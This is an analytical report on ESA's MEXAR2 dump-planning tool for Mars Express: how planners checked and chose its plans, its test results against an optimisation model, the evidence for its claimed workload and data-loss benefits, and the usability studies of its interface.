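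The sources differ on who wrote the tool. Cesta and colleagues say that ESA developed it in-house to validate MEXAR2's results and then gave it to them. A paper led by Rabenau, one of the planners, credits "a third party". Both could be true if another team at ESA or a contractor working there wrote it, since either would be a third party to the planners and the Italian developers. Neither paper names the programmers.

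The accounts do agree that the people who wrote the solver did not write the display tool. This matters for checking because a programmer who makes a mistake in a solver can easily repeat it in the display, which will then show a faulty plan as sound. Having different people write the two programs makes that less likely.

The tool was less independent of MEXAR2's data. Rabenau and colleagues describe the dump list as input for spreadsheets and visualisation programs, and MEXAR2 writes that list, including its predicted data volume for each instrument. If MEXAR2 misread an observation request, the display would presumably show the wrong volume. The display could reveal an overfull store or a strange pattern of dumps, but to catch a wrong input, somebody would have had to compare the volumes with the original requests or with what the spacecraft later reported.

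MEXAR2's interface showed planners little about how the solver reached its answer, so they reviewed the plan itself. That seems reasonable, because a plan for this problem is much easier to check than to find. The research prototype had used more graphics to show the internal model its solver worked on, because the developers were then trying to persuade ESA's staff to trust the whole approach. In the operational tool, they gave the interface what they call a more "conventional" role, which was to give planners access to the solver's functions.

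### Comparing one plan with another

If the first plan is unsatisfactory, the planner changes a setting or configuration and computes another for the same days. Rabenau and colleagues call this what-if analysis and give the effect of a different robustness setting as an example.

MEXAR2 keeps the results in the Solution Data Base. For any period, it shows a table of all the plans the planners have computed. Each line gives the plan's identifier, the solving strategy with its settings, and the plan's scores on the quality measures. Clicking on a line opens that plan's Data Report.

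In the earlier example, one lossless plan leaves both stores completely full and another leaves them 93.75% full. The table would list each plan's robustness beside its number of commands, so a planner could decide whether the extra room justified any extra commands.

Before MEXAR2, Cesta and colleagues say, planners were satisfied with a single solution, understandably, since every workable plan took several rounds of manual corrections. *Software Companion The MEXAR2 Support to Space Mission Planners* (Cesta, Cortellessa and Oddi, 2006) describes a new role for the planners, who could evaluate and compare solutions instead of spending all their time computing single ones. A 2007 article by Cesta and colleagues in *IEEE Intelligent Systems* adds that the tool helps planners choose the most robust plan for execution. Several of that article's authors worked on Mars Express at ESOC, so the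 endorsement comes from operators as well as developers.

Planners can compare only the plans that MEXAR2 has produced, and a better one may exist that none of their settings generated. The scores also leave out some things that a planner might care about. For example, a loss of 10 Mbit counts the same whether the data came from a routine measurement or from an observation that the scientists had waited months to make.

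### Deciding what to lose

That last difficulty becomes serious when no setting gives a lossless plan. In the two-store example with a 60-Mbit window, the stores must lose 10 Mbit between them. Sending 50 Mbit from A and 10 from B puts the whole loss on B, while sending 40 and 20 puts it on A. The total loss is the same, and the algorithm has no scientific basis for choosing between the two plans.

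The planners can supply one by ranking A above B and switching on priority handling, which should make the plan favour A's data. They could also impose a dump of the store they most want to protect. The developers do not describe a separate control for choosing which data to sacrifice, so planners have to make that choice indirectly and check the Data Report to see where data were lost. Priorities apply to whole stores, so they cannot protect a valuable observation while exposing a dull one from the same instrument, because both sit in the same store and new data overwrite the oldest first.

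It is better to avoid the loss altogether, but planners need the scientists' help to do so. MEXAR2 can plan many days at once, so it can reveal an overloaded period while there is still time to change the observations. Cesta and colleagues say planners could then negotiate a different arrangement of the observation requests. In the example, the instrument that uses store B was due to add 30 Mbit after the window. If its team postponed 20 Mbit of that until after a later downlink, B would not need to send anything beforehand, and all the remaining data would fit.

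The planners could not make this change on their own. According to the accounts, they reported the likely overwrite to the scientists, who then updated their requests. The planners therefore had authority over the dumps but not the observations. MEXAR2 strengthened their case in the negotiation because they could name the store, the date and the volume of data at risk. They could also compute a new plan with the proposed change and see whether it solved the problem or moved it to another instrument. All this required the warning to come while the medium-term plan could still be changed.

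### From the chosen plan to the spacecraft

Once the planners settle on a plan, ESOC's planning system generates the formal request for the spacecraft by combining its operations request template with parameter values from the operational database.

The plan could still change after this, because planners occasionally had to recompute it just before sending the commands to the spacecraft. ESA says that ground station passes could be only a few hours apart. A late recomputation would leave little time to read files and compare alternatives, but the sources do not record how long a normal review took or which checks planners kept when they were in a hurry.

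### What final authority meant

The developers say that planners kept control over how dump plans were made, but whether that is true depends on the kind of control they mean.

There is good evidence that planners could choose between plans. The Solution Data Base existed for that purpose, and both the developers and a planner at ESOC describe comparing alternatives. Planners could also influence a plan before MEXAR2 computed it by setting priorities, adjusting settings and imposing dumps. They could presumably reject every plan. Since the file formats had stayed the same, they might also have been able to return to the earlier tool for a few days, but neither Rabenau and colleagues nor Cesta and colleagues report that they did so after February 2005.

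There is much less evidence that planners could edit single dumps. Neither of these two papers, which give the fullest accounts of the tool, describes a way to move one dump in a finished plan and keep everything else in place. A planner who disliked a particular dump would change the inputs and compute again, and the new plan might differ in other places too. Planners may have been able to alter the output files by hand, since people and other programs had to read them, but neither paper mentions this. Recomputing also has an advantage, because it takes later effects into account, whereas a dump moved by hand can cause an overflow days later.

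There is no evidence that planners checked every command, although the dump plan lists them all. In the developers' tests on data from the first half of 2005, plans averaged roughly 16 to 24 dump commands a day. At that rate, a two-day plan contains 32 to 48 commands, which a careful person could read through before sending the plan. A four-week plan contains about 450 to 660, and checking each one would have used up much of the time that the tool was meant to save. It seems more likely that planners read the totals, looked at the graphs and examined individual dumps when something appeared wrong. This is an inference from the numbers and the design of the outputs, because nobody describes the routine in such detail.

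The largest gap in the published account is how many plans the planners changed or rejected. Neither Rabenau and colleagues nor Cesta and colleagues, in the longer 2006 paper, report a figure, and the abstracts of the 2006 *Software Companion* paper and the 2007 magazine article don't include one. They describe what the tool lets planners do, such as exploring alternatives and choosing the most robust plan, but not what planners did in day-to-day use.

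The descriptions don't show how often the planners changed or replaced MEXAR2's first plan. They may have regularly computed three or four alternatives, found weaknesses in the first and sent up the second or third. Or they may have glanced at the loss total, seen a zero and accepted the first plan almost every time. If the first plan was nearly always good, accepting it was sensible, and a low rate of changes would be a sign of quality. But a low rate could also come from habit or lack of time. Telling these explanations apart would take a record of the planners' reasons or of the problems they missed.

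Some of this information may once have existed at ESOC. The Solution Data Base listed every plan computed for a period, with its settings, so anyone with access could have counted the alternatives the planners tried. The developers' description does not mention a field recording which plan the planners finally sent, or why.

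## Computational tests on mission data

The developers tested MEXAR2 on several weeks of real observation requests and downlink windows from Mars Express. They recorded the predicted data loss, the number of dump commands and the computing time, which give some idea of how good the program's first plans were. The solver calculates the loss from the data volumes in the requests, so the test did not measure how much data the spacecraft lost in flight.

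### Four periods from 2005

In their 2006 paper, Cesta and colleagues used four periods of 14 to 31 days from the first half of 2005. They compared the periods by load ratio, the volume of data generated divided by the volume the downlink windows could carry. They planned each period twice, and the second run differed mainly in having additional input thresholds. In the table, the figure before each arrow is from the first run and the figure after it is from the second.

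| Period in 2005 | Load ratio | Store operations | Computing time (s) | Average dumps per day | Most dumps in a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January to 14 February | 0.80 | 1,534 → 838 | 209 → 22 | 17.8 → 17.3 | 57 → 34 |
| 11 to 30 April | 0.63 | 1,314 → 688 | 323 → 12 | 22.9 → 22.5 | 32 → 33 |
| 22 May to 5 June | 0.18 | 605 → 334 | 7 → 4 | 16.7 → 16.2 | 33 → 29 |
| 5 to 20 June | 0.20 | 850 → 399 | 22 → 8 | 23.7 → 20.1 | 32 → 27 |

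None of the eight plans lost any data or left any on board at the end. In the January period, for example, the instruments and the spacecraft generated 78,323 Mbit, and the plan sent all of it to Earth.

This result means little for the two later periods. In late May the windows could carry more than five times the data generated, so a much cruder method might also have avoided losses. January and February were harder because the windows could carry an average of 3.2 Gbit a day while the spacecraft produced 2.5 Gbit. That left some spare capacity, but not necessarily when a particular store needed it. A month without losses under those conditions is a good result, at least in these tests.

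In every run, the volume sent equals the volume generated, so the memory stores were probably empty on the first day. In daily use, a plan starts with any data left over from the previous one, so the test runs may have had an easier start.

The test also has no baseline. The January period overlaps with the months when ESOC ran MEXAR2 alongside the earlier procedure, so plans made both ways probably existed for some of the same days, but Cesta and colleagues do not compare them. It is therefore unclear whether the planners' own plans would have lost, say, several per cent of the data in these periods, or nothing, in which case MEXAR2's only advantage was speed and convenience.

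### What the input thresholds changed

The test clearly shows how the thresholds affect the calculation. An input threshold keeps small dumps out of a plan indirectly, by changing the data the solver receives. Each observation request produces a series of data records, many of them small. Planners set the threshold for each store as a percentage of its capacity. MEXAR2 merges consecutive small records for that store into one record of about the threshold's size, and treats all the merged data as arriving when the last small record does.

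The thresholds removed about half of the store operations in each period, leaving the program a smaller problem to solve. Computing time fell by a much larger factor in the two harder periods. For the January period it dropped from 209 seconds to 22. The April period took longest without the thresholds, at 323 seconds, although it had fewer store operations than January and more spare capacity. The developers do not explain why, but the search for places to put the housekeeping dumps may have needed more attempts.

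The developers ran these tests on a Sun workstation with a 440 MHz processor and 256 MB of memory. Even on that machine, five minutes was a tolerable wait for a single plan covering several weeks, but the thresholds mattered more for comparing alternatives. Generating five versions of the January plan would have taken over 17 minutes without thresholds and less than two minutes with them.

The thresholds had an uneven effect on the number of commands. In January the most crowded day went from 57 dumps to 34, but the daily average fell by only about 3%, because the thresholds removed dumps from a few very busy days and left most of the plan about as long as before. In April the busiest day gained one dump. The period from 5 to 20 June had the largest fall in the daily average, about 15%.

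Reducing the number of dumps on the busiest days was useful in itself, because the time needed to send a plan to the spacecraft is proportional to the plan's length, and space for commands on board is limited. According to Tresoldi, the spacecraft keeps the commands for all its activities in one queue, which usually holds 3,000. If each dump needs a start and a stop command, a day with 57 dumps takes up 114 places, or nearly 4% of the queue, while a day with 34 dumps takes up about 2%.

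In *An Innovative Product for Space Mission Planning*, Cesta, Cortellessa and colleagues (2007) describe further experiments on how the solver settings, which they call "heuristic modifiers", affect the solving process. They present the settings as a way for users to produce different plans for the same problem.

### Could grouping the data hide a loss?

The 2005 runs with the additional thresholds also showed no losses, but the solver calculated this from the merged records. A plan that loses nothing on the merged records might still lose data when the original records arrive at their real times.

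Only the input threshold carries this risk of a hidden loss, because it changes the data themselves, while the other settings affect only which plan MEXAR2 chooses for the same data. Cesta and colleagues do not mention the risk, which is inferred from their description of how the threshold works.

For example, a store with a capacity of 100 Mbit might contain 95 Mbit, then receive 10 Mbit at 13:00 and another 10 at 15:00. The only downlink window is at 14:00, with room for 20 Mbit. With the threshold on, MEXAR2 merges the two arrivals and places them at 15:00.

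| Time | Event | Store level, original data (Mbit) | Store level, grouped data (Mbit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | Start | 95 | 95 |
| 13:00 | 10 Mbit arrive | 100, with 5 lost | 95 |
| 14:00 | 20 Mbit sent | 80 | 75 |
| 15:00 | 10 Mbit arrive | 90 | 95 |
| | **Total lost** | **5** | **0** |

No plan could have saved those 5 Mbit, because the store overflows an hour before the window opens. But the grouped calculation gives a loss of zero, because it moves the first arrival to a time when the store has room.

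Grouping can hide a loss in this way only if a dump from the same store falls between the first and last of the merged arrivals. Without such a dump, the store keeps filling until the last arrival, when the two calculations agree, so it cannot have been fuller earlier. For an instrument that has to point at Mars, grouping is therefore safe within a single observation, because the spacecraft cannot transmit during one. The risk arises when a group spans several observations, or when the data come from ASPERA, which records continuously.

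In the 2005 periods, the runs without the additional thresholds lost nothing, so a lossless plan existed for each period. But the plans from the grouped runs could still have lost data. If the store in the example also had a downlink window at 12:30, a plan for the original data would send at least 5 Mbit then to make room for the arrival at 13:00. A plan for the grouped data could wait until 14:00 and lose 5 Mbit unnecessarily.

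Replaying each plan against the ungrouped records would show whether it lost any data, but a simpler check would often be enough. Grouping can make a store look emptier than it is by at most the size of its threshold. So if a store's predicted peak plus its threshold is at most 100% of capacity, that store cannot overflow on the original data either. With a threshold of 5%, for example, a store is safe if its predicted peak is at most 95%. Cesta and colleagues give neither the thresholds nor the peaks for their runs, so readers cannot make this check.

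The developers may have replayed a grouped plan against ungrouped data, but their paper does not describe such a test. ESA's visualisation tool would have shown a hidden overflow if MEXAR2 wrote the original profiles to the dump list, but not if it wrote the merged records that the solver used. Rabenau and colleagues say that the list contained "data volume profiles", which could mean either.

A 5% threshold on a 300-Mbit store could hide a loss of at most 15 Mbit in each group, which is small given that planners already had to allow for volume predictions that were wrong by 10% or more. Even so, the runs without the additional thresholds are better evidence that MEXAR2 could plan these periods without losses.

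### How far the plans were from the best possible

Tresoldi's thesis compares MEXAR2 with his own optimisation program, whereas the developers' 2006 test does not compare it with any other method. Besides his work on the simplified problem, Tresoldi used both programs to plan nine cases from real mission data, each covering between 2 and 31 days. He did not compare MEXAR2 with plans that people made.

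After placing the housekeeping dumps, his program minimised the data left on board at the end, the number of science dumps, and the highest peak in any store, in that order. While minimising the number of dumps, it kept every store below 95% of capacity. Tresoldi ran MEXAR2 without priorities or a minimum dump duration, and with robustness set to its maximum. Five of the nine cases show the range of results.

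| Length of case | Dumps, Tresoldi | Dumps, MEXAR2 | Highest peak, Tresoldi | Highest peak, MEXAR2 | Time, Tresoldi (s) | Time, MEXAR2 (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days (days 70–71) | 21 | 24 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 0.02 | 3.9 |
| 2 days (days 80–81) | 25 | 47 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 0.02 | 3.4 |
| 14 days (days 70–83) | 156 | 280 | 95.0% | 94.6% | 1.0 | 244 |
| 21 days (days 80–100) | 220 | 385 | 95.0% | 99.4% | 900 | 834 |
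| 31 days (days 70–100) | 291 | 577 | 95.0% | 94.6% | 900 | 1,660 |

Over the nine cases, Tresoldi's plans needed about 41% fewer dumps on average than MEXAR2's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MEXAR2, because its settings favoured low peaks, which tend to require more commands, while his program gave priority to short plans. Tresoldi also does not list input thresholds among the settings he used. But in the developers' 2006 test, the additional thresholds never reduced the average number of dumps by more than about 15%, so they would probably not have eliminated the difference.

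MEXAR2's extra commands usually gained little. In six of the nine cases, its highest peak was less than half a percentage point below Tresoldi's. In one two-day case its peak was much lower, at 78.8% against Tresoldi's 95%, but it needed nearly twice as many dumps. In the other two-day case, MEXAR2's 24 dumps gave a peak of 47.3%, while Tresoldi's program could reach 38.5% with the same number. MEXAR2's plans were therefore workable but often noticeably worse than the best available, even on the measure it had been set to favour.

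MEXAR2's computing time also depended heavily on its settings. The developers' figures suggest that it could plan a month in seconds, but at maximum robustness it took almost 28 minutes to plan the 31-day case. Tresoldi's program solved five of the cases within a second, but in the other four it reached his 900-second limit and returned the best plan it had found by then. It also needed a commercial solver, because the free ones he tried ran into numerical errors with such large integers. MEXAR2's running time grew more steadily as the cases became longer, which Tresoldi considers an advantage.

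When Righini and Tresoldi published the work in 2010, they no longer ranked all their goals strictly. Their model, within what they describe as a decision support system, still ranked the first two of its four objectives but treated the other two as a trade-off.

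## What operations reported about workload and data return

The evidence on how MEXAR2 compared with plans made by people comes from the staff who ran Mars Express and from the developers, who described what changed once the tool was in use. None of the computational tests made that comparison. The best-known claim is that MEXAR2 halved the work of planning dumps. The staff and developers also reported less overtime, longer plans, earlier delivery, fewer losses and savings in ground-station time.

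### One estimate in six versions

The 50% figure appears in at least six places. Rabenau, the mission planner, and his co-authors give it once, the developers twice, and ESA three times, most strongly in a caption to a picture of the Mars Express planning room.

| Source | Size of the saving | What was saved | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabenau and colleagues | About 50% | Time in the dump planning cycle | "The previous implementation" |
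| Cesta and colleagues, longer 2006 paper | 50%, as an estimate | Time to produce plans | Earlier tools, by implication |
| Cesta and colleagues, short article | Up to 50%, as an estimate | Time to produce plans | Earlier tools, by implication |
| ESA, web page on the tool | 50% | "Time" in one paragraph, "effort" in another | Not stated |
| ESA, 2008 article | 50% | The planning team's workload for downlink plans | "The old manual method" |
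| ESA, picture caption | Over 50% | Workload | Not stated |

Half is the maximum in "up to 50%" but the minimum in "over 50%". Neither the developers nor ESA mentions a new measurement that would explain the change, so the differences probably arose as people repeated the claim.

The versions also come from a small group of people. Two of Rabenau's co-authors, Amedeo Cesta and Angelo Oddi, developed MEXAR2. A third, Alessandro Donati of ESOC, praises the tool in ESA's 2008 article. In their longer paper, the developers refer readers to Rabenau for the complete list of benefits. The six versions should therefore count as one estimate.

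None of the six includes hours, staff numbers or a method of timing. Cesta and colleagues come closest to explaining where the 50% figure came from. They report that a final interview with the users brought out "a number of important benefits", then describe operational results that include the 50%. The figure was probably the planners' own judgement, given in conversation.

In the abstract of their 2006 *Software Companion* paper, Cesta and colleagues write only that planning time "significantly decreased", and the abstract of their 2007 magazine article gives no figure for time. The published saving for RAXEM, the sister tool, is four to six hours a week, so this kind of figure was possible.

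### What took half as long

Time, effort and workload are different quantities. If two planners used to spend three hours together on a plan, and one now does it alone in three hours, the effort has halved from six person-hours to three, but the plan takes just as long. ESA's web page uses "time" and "effort" interchangeably. Rabenau's "dump planning cycle" is more specific, and presumably covers everything from collecting the inputs to having a usable plan.

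The size of the saving also depends on what MEXAR2 is compared with. Rabenau's "previous implementation" most naturally means the earlier dump tool, while ESA's "old manual method" suggests the fully manual scheduling that planners had already abandoned by then. If a plan took twelve hours by hand, eight with the earlier tool and four with MEXAR2, the saving would be 50% against the earlier tool and 67% against manual work. The two percentages would be equal only if the earlier tool saved no time, which is unlikely, since the planners gave up manual scheduling partly because of the workload. ESA's "manual" is probably a loose description of the semi-automatic procedure, because the same article says that planners had used scheduling software.

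It is also unclear how much of the saving came from the algorithm. Rabenau and colleagues attribute the saving to the planners' clearer view of the whole process, which came partly from separate visualisation software. That makes sense, because the earlier tool already generated dump commands quickly, so most of the planners' time must have gone into checking and correcting them.

MEXAR2 could shorten this cycle in two ways. Its solver took account of when data arrived, so the first plan needed fewer corrections. Its outputs and display made each plan quicker to check. If a planner used to need four one-hour rounds, either halving the number of rounds or halving the length of each would halve the total time. The published figure is consistent with either change or a mixture of both.

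Separating the two effects would have required giving the planners a similar display for the earlier tool's plans. This was probably feasible because both tools produced a dump list, although someone would first have had to merge in the data volumes. If the display alone had saved a quarter of the time, for example, the solver would account for only half of the headline saving.

### Half of one task

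The 50% saving applies to dump planning, which was only one of a mission planner's duties. Others included checking the spacecraft's pointings and preparing the commands for other activities. According to ISTC-CNR's *Mars Express Data Planning Tool MEXAR2 Maintenance*, ESOC solves the dump problem weekly, so the saving is convenient to measure by the week. The share of a planner's week saved depends on how much of it dump planning used to take.

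| Share of the week spent on dump planning | Hours before | Hours after | Share of the whole week saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 2 | 5% |
| 25% | 10 | 5 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 25% |
| 100% | 40 | 20 | 50% |

The true share is unknown. The developers say that a team worked continuously on the downlink during the first six months at Mars, which would put each member in the last row, but scheduling was largely manual then. By the time MEXAR2 arrived, the planners had been using the earlier tool for perhaps eight months, and the share may have been much lower. ESA's caption credits MEXAR2 with reducing "workload by over 50%" without naming the task, so readers may assume the last row applies.

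Saving even a few hours a week could have mattered if those hours fell at bad times. Cesta and colleagues write that the old procedure "quite often obliged staff to work overtime" and that MEXAR2 ended this. They don't say how many hours of overtime staff had worked, or over what period it stopped. The claim is plausible even if MEXAR2 saved little time. If the planners had six hours before a deadline and the work took eight, halving it would remove two hours of overtime and leave two hours to spare. ESOC could have checked the claim against staff records, but the developers cite none, and Rabenau does not mention overtime.

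### From one day to twenty-eight

MEXAR2 let planners work further ahead. Before MEXAR2, they had for a time followed a rule that data should reach Earth within a day of being created. With it, they could compute a plan for a full medium-term period of 28 days. In *Mars Express: 20 Years of Mission, Science Operations and Data Archiving*, a 2024 history of the mission's operations, Cardesin-Moinelo, Godfrey and colleagues describe the artificial intelligence system as producing the detailed dump plan during medium-term planning, which begins about three months before the spacecraft carries out the plan.

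The figures of one day and 28 are not directly comparable, because the first was a working rule and the second is a capability. The earlier tool could also read the windows for a medium-term plan. Rabenau and colleagues say that distributing dumps over a day or several days "proved to be difficult" with it, not that it was impossible. In 2006 the developers still described short-term plans that covered one or two days, so planners had not stopped making short plans.

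A longer horizon helps because a plan can be valid for one day and still cause a loss on the next. In the earlier example, a 300-Mbit store holds 200 Mbit and is about to receive 150. If the observation comes early on Tuesday, before any downlink window opens, Monday's plan is still valid, but Tuesday's plan can't prevent the loss of 50 Mbit. A plan for both days would send another 50 Mbit on Monday if a window had room.

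MEXAR2 almost certainly made it easier to foresee overflows. How often this prevented a loss is unknown, because the accounts include no count of the overflows that planners found early or the observations that scientists moved as a result.

### How much data was being lost?

"With MEXAR2, any loss of stored data packets has been largely eliminated," Fred Jansen, the mission manager, said in ESA's 2008 article. In the same article, Donati describes the losses under the old method as occasional. There is no figure for either period, so the size of the improvement is unknown. Largely eliminating a 5% loss would have been a considerable gain for science, but the gain would have been small if the old method lost only 0.5%, even though losses that small would still have affected individual scientists.

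In slides from 2013, which cover a later period, ESA puts the mission's data return at 98%. It attributes the loss of less than 0.5% of the data to the downlink, less than 1% to events on board and less than 0.5% to planning. The spacecraft was then returning 50–100 Gbit a month, so on-board losses were at most 0.5–1 Gbit a month, about the size of one very large camera observation, and planning losses were at most half that.

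These are good results for a spacecraft that had been at Mars for almost ten years, and they are consistent with Jansen's statement. But the slides contain no figure from before 2005 and no statement that MEXAR2 produced the results. The categories are also undefined, so an overwritten packet might count as an on-board loss or as a planning loss, and the on-board category may include memory faults that no dump plan could prevent.

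The claims about increased data return are harder to assess. According to the abstract of the 2007 magazine article, MEXAR2 "significantly increased the data return over the whole Mars-Express mission duration". This cannot be literally true of the whole mission, because the tool entered use about fourteen months after the spacecraft reached Mars. Better dump planning also cannot return more data than the instruments produce. In the January and February 2005 test period, the spacecraft generated 78 Gbit, so no plan could have returned more unless scientists had added observations.

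MEXAR2's plans may well have helped increase the amount of science data returned. Cesta and colleagues say that reliable data return allowed "a more intensive science activity on board", and a planner who can show that another observation will fit has less reason to refuse it. But Rabenau and colleagues attribute the growth in science data mainly to the additional ground stations. The 2013 slides compare the 50–100 Gbit a month with a requirement of 16 Gbit, so the mission far exceeded its original aim, but how much MEXAR2 contributed is unknown.

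### Earlier data and cheaper passes

Both the developers and ESA say that data reached scientists earlier, which is plausible given how the algorithm works. But nobody reports the average delay before and after the change, although the developers used delivery delay as one measure of a plan's quality. The saving could be twenty minutes or a day. Earlier delivery also matters less than the other benefits because the mission did not require it. A scientist preparing the next observation might gain from having the data a day sooner, but the difference is negligible for a study that takes months.

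The claim about ground stations matters more in practice. Michel Denis, who managed the spacecraft's operations, told ESA that the team could "free expensive ground station time for other missions". ESA's web page also reports that better plans reduced the coverage the mission needed. Neither source gives the number of hours freed or their cost.

If a plan shows that a pass will carry little or no data, the planners can shorten it or give it up. Cardesin-Moinelo and colleagues describe planners trimming passes this way to reduce unused capacity. MEXAR2's file of unused windows would have made such passes easier to find.

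But much of the spare time came from the faster link. In the developers' two test periods from late May to 20 June 2005, the spacecraft needed only about a fifth of its downlink capacity, so planners could probably have released some station time with the old tool too. The long-term figures show no obvious reduction in station time. Around 2005, Pischel and colleagues based their calculations on eight hours of transmission a day, and the 2024 history gives a nominal allocation of eight hours of station time a day. Transmission time and station time are not quite the same, and antenna sharing has since changed the cost of a pass, so Denis could be right about the period he had in mind.

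### What else changed in 2005

Comparisons of the old and new procedures from memory are hard to interpret because the link rate rose around the time the tool changed. The planners used the earlier dump tool mostly in the second half of 2004, when the minimum link rate was 28 kbps. MEXAR2 entered daily use in February 2005, and by late March the minimum was 91 kbps. A slow link leaves little idle time for corrections, so the planners used the old tool when the work was hardest, and the work became easier within weeks of the switch to MEXAR2.

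In the developers' test data, the average capacity of the windows rose from 3.2 to 10.4 Gbit a day between the January and June periods, while production fell from about 2.5 to 2.0 Gbit. With the same software, a procedure that needed five rounds of corrections in January might therefore have needed one in June.

Experience would also have helped, because by early 2005 the planners had worked with the spacecraft at Mars for a year and knew which stores caused trouble. They had also relaxed the rule about sending data within a day. This made plans easier to find, although the new tool may have made it practical to relax the rule.

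Other changes made the work harder. The spacecraft deployed the two main booms of its radar, MARSIS, in May and June 2005, bringing another instrument into use. In 2006, a season of long eclipses forced controllers to switch off all the science instruments from 23 August to 17 September. The total data lost in 2006 would be lower simply because the instruments produced no data for almost four weeks.

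Memory faults in 2011 led ESA to introduce a new way of sending commands to the spacecraft in files. Cardesin-Moinelo and colleagues say that the planning process became more automated as a result and "takes about half as long". That saving came from a different change and applies to a broader process than the downlink planning MEXAR2 handled, so planners' workload in 2015 would be little help in estimating how much time MEXAR2 had saved ten years earlier.

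### A comparison that ESOC could have made

The best opportunity for a comparison came before MEXAR2 entered daily use, when ESOC ran it alongside the old procedure for three months. Both methods had the same observations, windows and link rates, so most of the complications above would not have applied. At one plan every day or two, three months would have provided roughly 45 to 90 pairs of plans. Rabenau and colleagues do not report the results, and neither do Cesta and colleagues in their longer paper.

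To test the workload claim, planners would have needed to record how long they worked on each plan, including checks and corrections, and how many rounds it took. They would also have needed to vary which method they used first, because someone who has just planned a day with one tool already knows where the difficult stores are and will be quicker with the other. Having different people make the two plans would avoid this problem, provided they took turns with each tool.

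Data losses need a different comparison, because only one plan can run on the spacecraft. ESOC could have checked both plans against the data volumes the instruments actually produced and calculated how much each plan would have lost. Over a longer period, it could have compared the share of data lost in months with similar load ratios. The records probably existed, since Cardesin-Moinelo and colleagues say ESOC reports gaps in the returned science data to the instrument teams.

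### Reasons to believe the planners, and reasons for doubt

The planners' estimate still has some value without the missing measurements. Rabenau worked on the planning side and knew both procedures. Someone who does a task every few days can usually tell when it takes about half as long, even if the true saving is 35% or 60%. The team also used both methods under the same conditions during the three months of parallel work, which partly answers the objection about link rates.

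The estimate is also moderate. Rabenau and colleagues considered the whole cycle and shared the credit with another team's software. MEXAR2 could compute a plan for several weeks in seconds or minutes, and comparing only that step with hours of manual work would have suggested a saving of well over 90%. They also point out that the mission had never required the early delivery of data, which they could easily have presented as a success. The saving is easy to explain, because the tool took over tasks that planners had been repeating by hand.

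However, nearly everyone who reported the benefits had a stake in the project. ESA sponsored the developers' work, two of the developers helped write the planners' account, and ESA's 2008 article promoted the technology for future missions. A round figure recalled in an interview can easily be too high, particularly if people remember the worst days under the old system. The planners could judge their own working time from experience, but they needed records to judge average delivery delays or the share of data lost.

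## What the usability studies found

The developers ran a series of usability studies, starting with the prototype and ending with the interview in which planners described MEXAR2's benefits. They did so because ESA's staff were sceptical at the start of the project, and they expected that a program that was hard to use or understand would increase this scepticism.

### The glass box principle

Cortellessa and colleagues argue that earlier decision tools often failed because their makers concentrated on powerful algorithms and neglected the user. People distrust a tool that presents information badly or hardly explains its choices. Habit also makes them reluctant to switch, especially where a mistake could have serious consequences. The developers believe that people used to making decisions by hand will change their ways only for clear benefits, such as faster results, less tedium and certainty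 that the answers are correct. Above all, these people want to stay in charge of the final decision.

The developers' remedy is the glass box principle, under which the interface should present the program's internal model and its solutions in terms that users already understand. For a dump planner, these terms are observations, packet stores and downlink windows rather than the solver's variables and constraints.

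The principle allows the interface to leave some things out. The same paper says it should hide "useless details and technical complexity", and the prototype did not show why its algorithm had preferred one dump to another. Users could see the problem the program was solving and the plan it produced, but the developers left explanations of individual difficulties, such as an overloaded downlink window, for future work.

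The developers also wanted users to take part in the solving. They argue that algorithms are better at long, repetitive searches, but human planners know things about the mission that are hard to encode in a program. Users should therefore be able to either run one algorithm from start to finish or improve a plan step by step.

### What the prototype displayed

The main screen of MEXAR, the 2002 prototype, had a text list of the observation requests on the left and three stacked charts on the right. The top chart had a row for each instrument, with a numbered rectangle for each observation. The middle chart showed how much data a packet store held over time, with a line marking its capacity. The bottom chart showed the downlink windows and the dumps, with grey areas where the spacecraft could not transmit.

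Before the solver ran, the curve in the middle chart could rise above the capacity line, reaching 350 Mbit for the 300-Mbit store in the earlier example. A planner could look straight up to find the observation responsible, and straight down to find a window that opened before it. After the solver had added its dumps, the planner could see whether the curve stayed below the line. This worked only if the three charts scrolled together, and the developers say that building them took a major programming effort.

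The prototype also presented the solution as a table, because ESA's planners mostly worked with numbers in spreadsheets. The table showed how the program had split an observation's data among several dumps and when the data would reach Earth. Planners could save the table as a file for use in other programs. The developers hoped this familiar format would let planners get used to the charts gradually.

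A second screen, the Solution Explorer, let users who wanted to take part in the search save a plan, try to improve it with different algorithm settings, then go back and try another route. It displayed the results as a branching tree. The developers built it mostly to show ESA's staff what was possible.

Cortellessa and colleagues write that the synchronised charts were "instrumental for convincing the ESA personnel" that the solver addressed exactly the problem they had. This is plausible, since a planner could spot a missing store or an impossible dump much more easily on a chart than in a set of formal constraints. But the developers are making this claim about their own work, and they cite no interviews or before-and-after comparison to support it. They also thank four of the mission's planners, including Rabenau and Denis, for supporting the work, so some of the people they convinced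 may have helped to define the problem.

Any agreement they reached came before launch, when nobody had yet planned real dumps at Mars. Rabenau and colleagues later wrote that the study stopped at its final presentation because the operational requirements were incomplete and interface descriptions were missing. The developers learned of additional constraints when they returned to the problem in 2004. The charts could therefore show planners the problem as they understood it in 2002, which differed slightly from the one they later faced.

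### Four people thinking aloud

The developers tested the prototype's interface with the think-aloud method, in which participants say what they are thinking as they work. The experimenter watches silently and notes where participants get stuck.

Two doctoral students and two research programmers took part. They had experience with planning and scheduling systems but no connection to the project. None was a mission planner, because the developers could not run experiments with the real users while building the prototype. Three participants received training beforehand, in sessions of 60 and 30 minutes, and the fourth had none.

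The test lasted about an hour and had three tasks. Participants first loaded a dump-planning problem and examined it, for example to see how much data the observations produced. They then solved it and inspected the plan. Finally, they improved that plan or generated others, and chose the one they considered best for execution. The developers recorded the participants' voices and screens, interviewed them afterwards, and wrote a report on each aspect of the interface that helped or caused trouble.

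The participants liked having both charts and text. They looked at the charts first to get an overall picture, then used the text to check their answers or find exact details. The developers concluded that the charts should also be layered, starting with a simple overview that users could expand.

The algorithm settings caused much more trouble. The screen explained the algorithms and their parameters poorly, and sometimes not at all. Participants became confused and sceptical, and tended to choose at random. Mission planners would probably have found it even harder than these four participants did to choose between a greedy solver and a random sampler. The developers accepted that planners would not have the background to understand the parameters, and proposed describing them in more familiar terms.

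This finding supports part of the glass box theory, because participants became sceptical of the part of the program that nobody had explained to them. But it counts against giving users more control for its own sake, since a planner who picks a setting at random adds no knowledge to the plan.

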